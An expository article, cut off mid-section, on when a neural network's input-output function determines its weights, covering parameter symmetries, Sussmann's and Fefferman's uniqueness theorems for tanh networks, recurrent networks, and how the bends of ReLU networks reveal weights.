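# Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks: When a Network's Function Determines Its Weights

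## What it means for a function to determine a network's weights

A feedforward neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights and biases. Training changes these parameters until the network's outputs are useful. Once the parameters are set, the network computes one definite function from inputs to outputs. Identifiability concerns how much someone could infer about the parameters if they knew the function's exact output for every possible input.

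Statisticians have long cared whether a model's function determines its parameters. The formula for a coefficient's standard error assumes that the data favor one value of the coefficient over nearby values, and Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) remark in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* that the field has traditionally treated identifiability as a virtue in a model. The question also matters to anyone who interprets the weights of a trained network. Calling a neuron the network's edge detector assumes that every network with exactly the same behavior would have such a neuron. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, call identifiability critical for interpretability in representation learning.

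### From parameters to function

An input $x$ is a list of numbers. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to every entry. The output layer only multiplies and adds. With $L$ hidden layers,

$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\big(W^{(\ell)}a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad f_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}a^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)},$$

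where $\ell$ runs from 1 to $L$ and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, and the list of layer widths is the architecture. Two activation functions matter most here: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero, and $\tanh$, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

The realization map takes $\theta$ to $f_\theta$. The fiber of a function is the set of all parameters, within one architecture, that the map takes to that function. The definition fixes the architecture because networks of different depths can realize the same function. For example, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(z)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, one can add a layer to a ReLU network that passes every value along unchanged. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) addresses the wider problem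 of describing all networks of any architecture that realize a given function with a given activation.

### A network with two hidden neurons

Take one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) + 4.$$

This network has seven parameters. At $x = 1$ the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 3, so $f(1) = 4 - 3 + 4 = 5$.

Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters, because the 3 in the first row of $W^{(1)}$ moves to the second. The output is the same sum in another order, $-3 + 4 + 4 = 5$. We can also multiply the incoming weight and bias of the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1)$ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, which turns its term into $0.2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(30x-10)$. At $x=1$ this term is $0.2 \cdot 20 = 4$, as before, so the output is still 5. The output is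 unchanged at every input because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$. A negative factor does not preserve the output in general. With a factor of $-1$, the term becomes $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-3x+1)$, which is 0 at $x=1$, and the output drops to 1.

With $\tanh$ in place of ReLU, the sign flip still preserves the function, but the rescaling changes it. For example, the function $g(x) = 2\tanh(3x-1) - \tanh(x+2) + 4$ has $g(1) \approx 1.928 - 0.995 + 4 = 4.933$. Flipping the signs of the first neuron's weights and bias turns its term into $-2\tanh(-3x+1)$, which is still 1.928 at $x=1$ because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 instead makes the term $0.2\tanh(20) \approx 0.2$ at $x=1$, which lowers the output to 3.205.

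Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out the reordering symmetry in 1990. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) traces the literature on redundant parameters back to that observation. Reordering the neurons in a layer preserves the network's function for any activation, provided that they all share it. Other symmetries depend on the activation. The table below follows the catalogue in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), with the sigmoid added.

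| Activation | Identity behind the symmetry | What one can do besides reordering |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | $\sigma(\lambda z) = \lambda\sigma(z)$ for $\lambda > 0$ | Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$, its outgoing weights by $1/\lambda$ |
| tanh | $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$ | Flip the sign of everything into and out of a neuron |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$ | Flip the signs, then add the old outgoing weights to the next layer's biases |
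| Power, $z^r$ | $(\lambda z)^r = \lambda^r z^r$ for $\lambda \neq 0$ | Multiply incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$, outgoing weights by $\lambda^{-r}$ |
| None (linear network) | $W_2W_1 = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)$ | Mix the whole layer with any invertible matrix $M$ and undo the mixing in the next layer |

The sigmoid row explains why Shen marks the sigmoid as having no sign flip, while Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, include it. Both are right, because the flip alone changes the function, but also correcting the biases restores it.

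For ReLU and tanh networks, these changes and reordering are the trivial symmetries, meaning those that every network of the type has, whatever its weights. A tanh layer with $H$ neurons has $2^H H!$ of them, including the one that changes nothing. That makes 8 for the network above and, by Reed and Marks's count, 3.7 billion for a layer of ten neurons. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that all the resulting copies of a network lie on one sphere in parameter space, because neither reordering nor flipping signs changes the size of any weight. In a ReLU network, the factor $\lambda$ can take any positive value, separately for each neuron, so the copies form continuous sheets that extend to infinity.

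### Unique up to what?

So no network with a hidden layer of this sort has unique weights, and every uniqueness theorem has to specify which changes to the parameters it allows. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) read the existing literature as suggesting that, for sigmoid-like activations and under suitable genericity conditions, the function should determine the architecture, weights and biases "up to certain symmetries induced by the nonlinearity". Zhao and colleagues give a general definition, in which parameters are identifiable up to a group $G$ of symmetries if, for any two points in the same fiber, some member of $G$ maps one to the other.

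The strength of such a theorem depends on $G$. In a linear network, the function determines only the product $W_2W_1$. If the weight matrices have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the input or the output, the weights are unique up to invertible mixing of the hidden neurons, so the function doesn't identify individual neurons. Uniqueness up to reordering and sign flips is much stronger, because the function then determines the set of hidden neurons up to sign, including the absolute value of every weight.

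The definition is also too strict in requiring its condition to hold for every fiber. Zhao and colleagues take an example from *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) in which the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$ computes the zero function at both $(a,b) = (0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, although no positive rescaling turns one into the other. Most work on ReLU networks therefore considers the identifiability of individual parameters. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Grillo and Montúfar call a parameter identifiable if its fiber contains only its copies under the trivial symmetries. A hidden symmetry exists when two parameters compute the same function but no trivial symmetry connects them.

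The easiest hidden symmetries to understand come from redundant neurons. McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, follow the mathematician Héctor Sussmann in listing three ways a neuron can be redundant in a network with one hidden layer. A neuron may have an outgoing weight of zero, in which case its incoming weights can be anything. Two neurons may receive the same input up to sign, in which case different outgoing weights can give the same sum, as in $2\tanh(z) + 3\tanh(z) = \tanh(z) + 4\tanh(z)$. Or a neuron may receive a constant input, so that it only adds a constant to the next bias. A network is minimal, or irreducible, if no version of the same architecture with fewer neurons in at least one hidden layer and more in none computes the same function. Hecht-Nielsen had asked whether reordering neurons and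 flipping signs are the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Sussmann proved in 1992 that they are for minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer, but minimality is not enough for ReLU networks.

### Global, local, finite and generic identifiability

Much of the vocabulary is older than deep learning, and toy models with one or two parameters show it best.

A parameter is globally identifiable if no other parameter gives the same function. For example, $f(x) = wx + b$ determines $w$ and $b$ because they are its slope and intercept. A parameter is locally identifiable if no other parameter in some small neighborhood of it gives the same function. In $f(x) = \sin(w)\,x$, $w$ and $w + 2\pi$ give the same function, but any small enough change in $w$ changes the slope. Finite identifiability allows a finite number of alternatives. In $f(x) = w^2x$, for instance,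 a slope of 9 means that $w$ is either $3$ or $-3$. For networks, authors usually count alternatives only after setting aside the trivial symmetries.

Generic identifiability allows exceptions, as long as they form a set of measure zero in parameter space, which a random draw from a continuous distribution would hit with probability zero. The network $f(x) = v\tanh(wx)$ is a simple example. For large $x$ the function levels off at $v$ or $-v$, depending on the sign of $w$, and its slope at zero is $vw$. These two facts determine $(v, w)$ up to a joint sign flip, unless $v$ or $w$ is zero, in which case the other can take any value.

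Authors don't use the terms uniformly. Usevich and colleagues call an architecture globally identifiable if almost all of its parameters are unique up to reordering and rescaling, so their "global" already includes "generic". Their running example has three inputs, two hidden neurons with a squaring activation, and two outputs. Its weights are unique in that sense whenever $W_2$ is invertible and the two rows of $W_1$ are linearly independent, which random matrices satisfy with probability one. Grillo and Montúfar prove a similar-sounding but weaker result, that nearly every ReLU architecture has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters. It is weaker because the open set, though it has positive volume, may leave out a part of parameter space that also has positive volume.

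It is also not always safe to ignore an exceptional set of measure zero. Constant functions fall in such a set, and Chatterjee and Sudijono base their argument on them. In the network $\gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$ with a sigmoid $\sigma$, setting $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0$ gives the constant 1/2 for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that if a smooth model is identifiable at a constant function, in a suitably strong sense, then there is some real relationship between input and output for which the model's best fit is that constant. Under mild conditions on the architecture and data, this cannot happen with neural networks, because the best-fitting network beats the constant prediction whenever there is a relationship to learn. Chatterjee and Sudijono take this to suggest that the lack of identifiability is part of what sets networks apart from classical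 models, a more favorable view of it than the statistical tradition would suggest.

Standard errors depend on local identifiability. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is invertible. For a regression with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this matrix is, up to a constant factor, the average of $\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^{\mathsf T}$ over the inputs, and the textbook formula for standard errors inverts it. For ReLU networks, the matrix has no inverse because of rescaling. In the example above, a small change to the first neuron's weight, bias and outgoing weight in the proportions $(3, -1, -2)$ leaves the output unchanged to first order at every input. Reordering neurons does not make the matrix singular, because the reordered copies of a typical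 network are separate points. da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026), in *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, cite both symmetries to explain why standard uncertainty formulas break down for deep weights, but in ReLU networks the singularity comes from rescaling. They freeze every layer except the last and do the statistics on the remaining parameters.

Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons have no rescaling symmetry, and McInerney and Burke compute standard errors for their weights. Redundant neurons can still cause problems. In simulations with six inputs, three of which had no effect, McInerney and Burke checked how often the estimated covariance matrix was positive definite, as a valid one must be. It always was with two hidden neurons and 5,000 observations, but with six hidden neurons it was positive definite in only 34.1% of runs. A small penalty on large weights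 raised that figure to 98.7%, although a usable matrix did not guarantee sound conclusions. With six hidden neurons and 2,000 observations, their significance tests detected effects for the irrelevant inputs in 30% to 37% of runs, when the error rate should have been 5%.

### The whole function or a finite sample

The definitions so far assume that the function is known on every input. If it is known only on some inputs, networks that differ elsewhere can look identical. The ReLU network above bends at $x = -2$ and at $x = 1/3$. When $x > 1/3$, both neurons are active and the formula simplifies to $6x - 2 - x - 2 + 4 = 5x$, so someone who sees only inputs above $1/3$ cannot tell this network from the single neuron $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. For this reason, *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) defines identifiability relative to a set of inputs and a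 family of candidate parameters, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a given set of inputs is enough for identifiability.

Actual data cover only finitely many inputs, and for ReLU networks no fixed list of them will do. The argument in *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) is short. Choose an interval from $a$ to $b$ that lies between two neighboring points of the list, let $m$ be its midpoint, and form

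$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-b).$$

This function is a small hat, positive between $a$ and $b$ and zero everywhere else. A second hat, twice as tall, is also zero at every point of the list. The two networks have three hidden neurons each and compute different functions, but their outputs are the same at every point of the list. Networks with analytic activations, a class of very smooth functions that includes tanh, cannot compute such hats, and for these networks a finite list can suffice.

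Proving that a function determines a network's weights is also different from finding those weights. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* states that it does not give a procedure for building a network from its function. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) treats efficient recovery from finitely many evaluations as the more practical question, which remains open even after the weights are proved unique.

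## Uniqueness theorems for tanh and similar networks

Sussmann's theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons,

$$f(x) = s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\tanh(w_i\cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight and $s$ is the output bias. Sussmann called such a network irreducible if no neuron is redundant in any of the three ways listed earlier. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, state the three conditions exactly: $a_i \neq 0$ for every $i$, $w_i \neq 0$ for every $i$, and $(w_i, b_i) \neq \pm(w_j, b_j)$ whenever $i \neq j$.

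Two irreducible networks that compute the same function have the same number of hidden neurons, and reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one network into the other. Sussmann proved this for a single output. Vlačić and Bölcskei extended it to several outputs in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability*. With several outputs, $a_i$ is a list of weights, and at least one of them must be nonzero.

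These conditions can be checked from the weights alone, whereas minimality depends on every smaller network that might compute the same function. The theorem implies that a network is minimal exactly when it satisfies the conditions. A network that violates one of them can lose a neuron without changing its function. Conversely, suppose a smaller network computed the same function as an irreducible one with $n$ neurons. Removing its redundant neurons would make it irreducible, and by the theorem it would then have $n$ neurons, which is impossible because it started with fewer.

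### Subtracting one network from another

Suppose that two irreducible networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function. Their difference is then zero at every input, and it consists of a constant plus a sum of tanh terms. If a neuron of $g$ matches a neuron of $f$ up to sign, flip its signs so that the match is exact, and combine the two terms. This leaves an equation

$$0 = c_0 + \sum_k c_k \tanh(w_k\cdot x + b_k)$$

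in which no two of the pairs $(w_k, b_k)$ agree up to sign. Suppose we also know that such a sum can vanish only if all its coefficients are zero, which is what it means for the functions to be linearly independent. A neuron of $f$ with no partner in $g$ would enter the sum with its own outgoing weight as the coefficient, and irreducibility does not allow that weight to be zero. So every neuron has a partner. The coefficient of a matched pair is the difference between the two outgoing weights, so those agree too, and so do the output biases.

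All the difficulty is therefore in the linear independence, and for tanh it comes from complex inputs. Start with a network that has one input. The function $\tanh(z)$ becomes infinite at the points $z = i\pi(k+\tfrac12)$, where $k$ is any integer. Such points are called poles. The neuron $\tanh(wx+b)$ has its poles at

$$x = \frac{-b + i\pi(k+\tfrac12)}{w},$$

which form a vertical column in the complex plane, centered at $-b/w$ and with spacing $\pi/|w|$. Near a pole that belongs to only one neuron, only that neuron's term grows without bound, so the sum cannot vanish unless the neuron's coefficient is zero.

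Neurons can share poles, though. For example, every pole of $\tanh(x)$ is also a pole of $\tanh(3x)$. But $\tanh(3x)$ has other poles, such as $i\pi/6$, so its coefficient must be zero. Once that term is removed, $\tanh(x)$ no longer shares its poles with any neuron, so its coefficient must be zero too. The general proof also removes neurons in order of decreasing $|w|$. Bioli and colleagues show that the neuron with the largest $|w|$ always has infinitely many poles of its own. A neuron in the same column with a smaller weight can share poles with it only if the ratio of the weights is a fraction $p/q$ in lowest terms with $p<q$, and then it shares the $k$-th pole only if $q$ divides $2k+1$. This never happens when $k$ is a multiple of all the $q$'s, so the largest neuron's coefficient must be zero. The same argument applies to the next largest neuron, and so on until only the constant is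 left, which must also be zero. For a network with several inputs, it is enough to restrict the function to one line through input space whose direction keeps the neurons distinct.

The function's poles also determine each neuron's weights up to sign. The earlier example $g(x) = 2\tanh(3x-1) - \tanh(x+2) + 4$ has a column of poles centered at $1/3$ with spacing $\pi/3$, which gives $|w| = 3$ and $b/w = -1/3$. Near each pole $x_0$ in this column, $g$ behaves like $\tfrac{2}{3}/(x-x_0)$, so $a/w = 2/3$. The other neuron's weights follow in the same way from a column centered at $-2$ with spacing $\pi$ and strength $-1$. Flipping the signs of $w$, $b$ and $a$ together leaves $|w|$, $b/w$ and $a/w$ unchanged, so this shared sign is the only thing about a neuron that remains undetermined.

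In an irreducible network, the trivial symmetries all lead to different points in parameter space, because a symmetry could leave the parameters unchanged only if two neurons agreed up to sign or a neuron had zero weights. With ten hidden neurons, the fiber therefore has exactly $2^{10} \times 10! = 3{,}715{,}891{,}200$ points, whereas redundant neurons produce continuous families of equivalent parameters. Kenji Fukumizu added a local version in 1996, showing that the information matrix of a network with one layer of sigmoid neurons is invertible exactly when the network is irreducible. By Rothenberg's criterion, the parameters of an irreducible network are then locally identifiable.

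The theorem still holds if the networks agree only on some small ball of inputs, because two analytic functions that agree on a ball agree everywhere. It also holds for sigmoid networks. Since the logistic sigmoid equals $\tfrac12(1+\tanh(t/2))$, every sigmoid network is a tanh network with rescaled weights and a shifted output bias.

### Recurrent networks and other activations

The neurons of a recurrent network feed back into one another over time. In one of the models that Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, studied, the states of $n$ neurons form a vector $x(t)$ that starts at zero and changes at the rate

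$$\dot x = \sigma(Ax + Bu), \qquad y = Cx,$$

where $u$ is an input signal and $y$ is the output signal. An outside observer sees only which $y$ results from which $u$. If $\sigma$ is linear, this behavior fixes the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ only up to an invertible mixing of the neurons, as in the linear feedforward network described earlier. For a nonlinear $\sigma$, Albertini and Sontag proved that generic weights are unique up to reordering, plus sign flips if $\sigma$ is an odd function like tanh. The exceptional weights are those at which certain polynomials vanish. The activation must be smooth, with $\sigma(0)=0$, $\sigma'(0)\neq0$ and $\sigma''(0)=0$, and at least one of its higher derivatives at zero must be nonzero.

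A single neuron without feedback shows why such a weak assumption can be enough. Suppose that $c\,\sigma(bu) = \bar c\,\sigma(\bar b u)$ for every $u$, and that $\sigma'''(0) \neq 0$. Comparing first derivatives at $u=0$ gives $cb = \bar c\bar b$, and comparing third derivatives gives $cb^3 = \bar c\bar b^3$. If $cb \neq 0$, dividing the second equation by the first gives $b^2 = \bar b^2$. If $\sigma$ is linear instead, only the first equation is available, so the function determines only the product $cb$.

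Discrete-time networks need a stronger assumption on the activation than continuous-time ones. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag require it to have infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, so an odd analytic activation cannot be a polynomial, whereas in continuous time it only has to be nonlinear. They also adopt Sussmann's conditions, that every neuron contributes directly to some output and that the rows of $B$ are nonzero and distinct up to sign, and add a condition on how far the inputs can steer the state. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, they allow the network to start from an unknown state and show that its behavior determines both the weights and the starting state, up to the same symmetries. The network must be observable, meaning that for any two starting states some input signal produces different outputs. Within the class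 they consider, uniqueness fails without observability, because the same weights with two indistinguishable starting states give the same behavior.

The 1993 paper also covers two networks whose activations are unknown and may differ. The input-output behavior then essentially determines both the activation and the weights. It cannot determine the activation completely, because replacing $\sigma(x)$ by $\sigma(x/a)$ and multiplying $A$ and $B$ by $a$ leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

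For feedforward networks with one hidden layer, the subtraction argument works with any odd activation whose shifted and rescaled copies are linearly independent, except when two copies are equal up to sign. Albertini and Sontag call this the independence property. In *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks* (1992), Helmke and Williamson used a connection with rational functions to settle uniqueness for almost any analytic activation. In 1994, Věra Kůrková and Paul Kainen characterized the pairs of weight settings that compute the same function when the activation is asymptotically constant, meaning that it levels off toward a constant in each direction.

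Leveling off does not guarantee uniqueness by itself. The clipped ReLU, $\rho(t) = \min(1, \max(0,t))$, is constant below 0 and above 1, but it satisfies

$$\rho(t) = \tfrac12\rho(2t) + \tfrac12\rho(2t-1).$$

At $t = 0.8$, for example, the right side is $\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.6 = 0.8$. Two neurons can therefore replace one, two more can replace either of those, and so on indefinitely. Any uniqueness theorem for asymptotically constant activations has to exclude such identities or count them among the symmetries.

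### Reading the layers of a deep network off its singularities

In a deep network, the neurons of the second layer receive unknown functions as inputs, so subtracting one network from another no longer gives a simple sum. In 1994, Charles Fefferman proved in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* that, under certain conditions, the function of a tanh network of any depth determines the number of layers, the width of each layer and all the weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips. Fefferman and Markel outline the proof in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*.

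With every input except one set to zero, each output is a function of the remaining input $t$, which we allow to be complex. Each first-layer neuron has a column of poles, as before. A second-layer neuron applies tanh to a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. Near a first-layer pole $t_0$, this sum is roughly $wA/(t-t_0)$, where $w$ is the weight between the two neurons and $A$ is the strength of the pole. As $t$ approaches $t_0$, the sum grows without bound and keeps passing close to the values $i\pi(k+\tfrac12)$ at which tanh is infinite, so the second-layer neuron's poles accumulate at $t_0$. In $\tanh(\tanh(t))$, for instance, the inner function has a pole at $i\pi/2$, and the full function has poles above and below it at distances of about 0.57, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and so on. With a third layer, new poles accumulate at each second-layer pole.

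This nesting determines the network's depth. Starting with all the singularities of the output, we keep only the points at which others accumulate, and repeat this with the remaining points until none are left. The number of rounds is the number of tanh layers, counting the tanh that Fefferman's networks also apply at the output. The last points to disappear are the first-layer poles, and their columns give the number of first-layer neurons and, up to sign, each neuron's weights and bias.

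The next layer can be recovered from the singularities that accumulate at one of these poles. At these singularities, the values of $A/(t-t_0)$ approach evenly spaced sequences, one for each neuron in that layer. The spacing within a sequence is $\pi/|w|$, which gives the size of the weight. Recovering the biases takes more work, but in principle the whole network can be rebuilt this way, layer by layer.

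Vlačić and Bölcskei list the conditions that Fefferman placed on the network:

- Every bias is nonzero, and the biases within a layer have different absolute values.
- Every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.
- If two neurons in a layer of width $D$ receive weights from the same neuron, the ratio of those weights is not a fraction $p/q$ with $q$ between 1 and $100D^2$.

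The condition on ratios is there because evenly spaced sequences can be ambiguous. As Fefferman and Markel point out, the odd integers and the even integers together are indistinguishable from the sequence of all integers. Singularities can also disappear when two neurons have a pole at the same point, because their contributions to the next layer may cancel there. The conditions do not rule this out, so the full proof works with sets of singularities that match only approximately.

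The parameters that violate these conditions form a set of measure zero, but many real networks have parameters in that set. Some networks have layers without biases, and pruning sets weights to zero. A convolutional layer violates the conditions on both weights and biases, because each neuron connects to only a small patch of the input and many neurons share the same weights and bias.

Even the condition on ratios fails in practice, because computers store weights with finite precision. A 32-bit floating-point number is, up to sign, a whole number below $2^{24}$ times a power of two. For any two nonzero weights, dividing the one with the larger power of two by the other gives a fraction whose denominator is below $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. Fefferman's limit of $100D^2$ exceeds that once a layer has 410 neurons. So no network with 32-bit weights and a layer that wide satisfies the condition,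 although random real weights satisfy it with probability one. Fefferman's theorem therefore doesn't cover such networks, but this doesn't mean that they have hidden symmetries.

### Deriving the symmetries from identities

Fefferman and Markel themselves suggested looking for minimal conditions and for results on other activations. Vlačić and Bölcskei did both in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability*, starting from the identities that an activation satisfies. An affine symmetry of an activation $\rho$ is an identity

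$$\sum_s \alpha_s\,\rho(\beta_s t + \gamma_s) = \zeta \qquad \text{for all } t,$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant and no smaller set of the terms satisfies such an identity. For tanh there is $\tanh(t) + \tanh(-t) = 0$, for the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(t) + \sigma(-t) = 1$, and for the clipped ReLU the identity above.

Each identity is a small network with constant output and can be used to alter larger networks. Replacing $\tanh(t)$ with $-\tanh(-t)$ flips the signs of one neuron. The clipped ReLU's identity replaces one neuron with two, or two with one. Vlačić and Bölcskei treat two networks as equivalent if a finite series of such substitutions turns one into the other. Sussmann had already shown that tanh has no affine symmetries other than its oddness and the trivial identity $\rho - \rho = 0$, so for tanh the substitutions amount to sign flips.

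Vlačić and Bölcskei found an exact criterion for when these substitutions produce every network that computes the same function. A network is regular if every neuron leads to an output and no substitution can shorten the network. The substitutions connect every pair of regular networks that compute the same function if and only if the only regular network that computes the zero function is the trivial one with no neurons. Vlačić and Bölcskei compare this to linear algebra, where the equation $Mx = y$ has at most one solution for each $y$ exactly when $Mx = 0$ only for $x = 0$. The criterion does for deep networks what subtraction does for networks with one hidden layer. ReLU, leaky ReLU and clipped ReLU all fail it, so affine identities alone cannot explain all their symmetries.

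For tanh, Vlačić and Bölcskei show that every nontrivial regular network has a pole and therefore cannot be zero everywhere. The proof goes up one layer at a time. Near a pole $p$ of the earlier layers, they change variables to $z' = 1/(z-p)$, which makes each neuron above look like $\tanh(\beta z' + \gamma)$ plus a correction inside the tanh that shrinks as $z'$ grows. The new poles of different neurons could cancel. Fefferman dealt with overlaps between sequences of poles by restricting the weight ratios, while Vlačić and Bölcskei measure how densely the poles of two neurons coincide along lines in the complex plane. If the density of shared poles is zero, the neurons cancel too few of each other's poles to affect the argument. If it is positive, the ratio of their $\beta$'s must be rational and their corrections must be proportional, so their inputs are the same up to scale and a constant.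 This reduces the problem to the case of one hidden layer. To handle several inputs, they fix the inputs one at a time at constant values that keep the network regular.

The resulting theorem covers any tanh network without loops, including networks with missing connections and connections that skip layers. It requires that every neuron have an input and lead to an output, and that no two neurons with the same sources have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exact negatives of each other. In an ordinary layered network, these are Sussmann's three conditions applied to every hidden layer. Biases may be zero or equal, and weights may have any ratio. A tanh network built from convolutional layers can meet the conditions because neurons that share weights but receive different patches have different sources.

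### Near-duplicates and uncovered activations

For tanh, then, uniqueness fails only when a neuron is redundant, and a fully connected network with random weights has no redundant neurons. But the theorem assumes exact equality of functions, and networks that are nearly equal can have very different weights. Bioli and colleagues consider pairs of neurons of the form

$$\frac{1}{h}\tanh\big((1+h)t\big) - \frac{1}{h}\tanh(t).$$

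For every small $h > 0$, this network is irreducible, so its weights are unique up to the eight trivial copies. With $h = 0.01$ the outgoing weights are 100 and −100, and with $h = 0.001$ they are 1,000 and −1,000. The two functions nevertheless differ by less than 0.005 at every input between −1 and 1, by Bioli and colleagues' error bound. As $h$ shrinks toward 0, the outgoing weights grow without limit while the function approaches $t/\cosh^2 t$, which no tanh network with one hidden layer computes exactly.

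This cannot happen around a function computed by an irreducible network with the same number of neurons. If a sequence of networks of that size approaches such a function on a bounded region, their weights approach those of the irreducible network, up to reordering and sign flips. Bioli and colleagues describe the result as qualitative. It doesn't show how close the functions must be before the weights are close, and if the irreducible network has two nearly identical neurons, the functions may have to be very close.

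A uniqueness theorem for one activation does not automatically carry over to another that looks the same on a plot, as an earlier theorem by Vlačić and Bölcskei shows. It concerns networks without clones, which are neurons in the same layer with the same incoming weights and bias. Clones are redundant under every activation, so uniqueness always requires their absence. Vlačić and Bölcskei construct activations arbitrarily close to tanh and to the clipped ReLU for which having no clones is also sufficient, so the function of such a network determines its weights up to reordering alone. Flipping a neuron's signs, which has no effect on the function under tanh, changes it under the nearby activation, though perhaps by too little to measure. Under the clipped ReLU, infinitely many networks without clones compute the zero function, even though activations arbitrarily close to it allow only one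 such network per function, up to reordering.

In practice, these theorems are also limited mainly by the activations they cover. In its overview of deep fully connected networks, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists identifiability proofs for sigmoid-like activations, tanh and certain polynomials. The list does not include GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, or ReLU, whose networks compute piecewise linear functions and so have no poles from which to recover the weights. For polynomial activations, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also derives uniqueness from linear independence, in this case of certain composed polynomials, but that independence is still a conjecture in general.

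## How the bends in a ReLU network's function reveal its weights

A ReLU network's function has bends instead of poles, and it can bend only where a neuron switches on or off. While no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its function is linear apart from a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own linear formula, and the boundaries between them show where neurons switch. To recover the weights, one must work out which neuron produces each piece of boundary.

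### Place, jump and orientation

The earlier example $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) + 4$ has slope 0 up to $x=-2$, slope −1 from there to $x=1/3$, and slope 5 after that. In general, a neuron that contributes $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ bends the function at $x=-b/w$ and changes the slope there by $a|w|$. If each bend comes from a single neuron, then up to rescaling, the slope increase of 6 at $x=1/3$ must come from $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13)$ or its mirror image $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac13-x)$, and the decrease of 1 at $x=-2$ must come from $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2)$ or $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-2)$.

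A neuron and its mirror image produce the same bend, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, which has no bend. The function's slope on the far left distinguishes them, since only neurons that point left are active there. This slope would be 0 if both neurons pointed right, −6 if only the first pointed left, 1 if only the second did, and −5 if both did. The actual slope is 0, so both neurons point right, and the function's constant value on the far left is the output bias, 4.

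This argument fails when the jumps cancel. The ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ has two formulas,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 1,$$

and the neurons on the right are the mirror images of those on the left. The slope changes by 1 at one bend and by −1 at the other, so flipping both neurons has no effect on the slope at the far left.

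With several inputs, a first-layer neuron bends the function along the hyperplane $w\cdot x+b=0$, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example with two inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6\\ &\quad= \mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10.\end{aligned}$$

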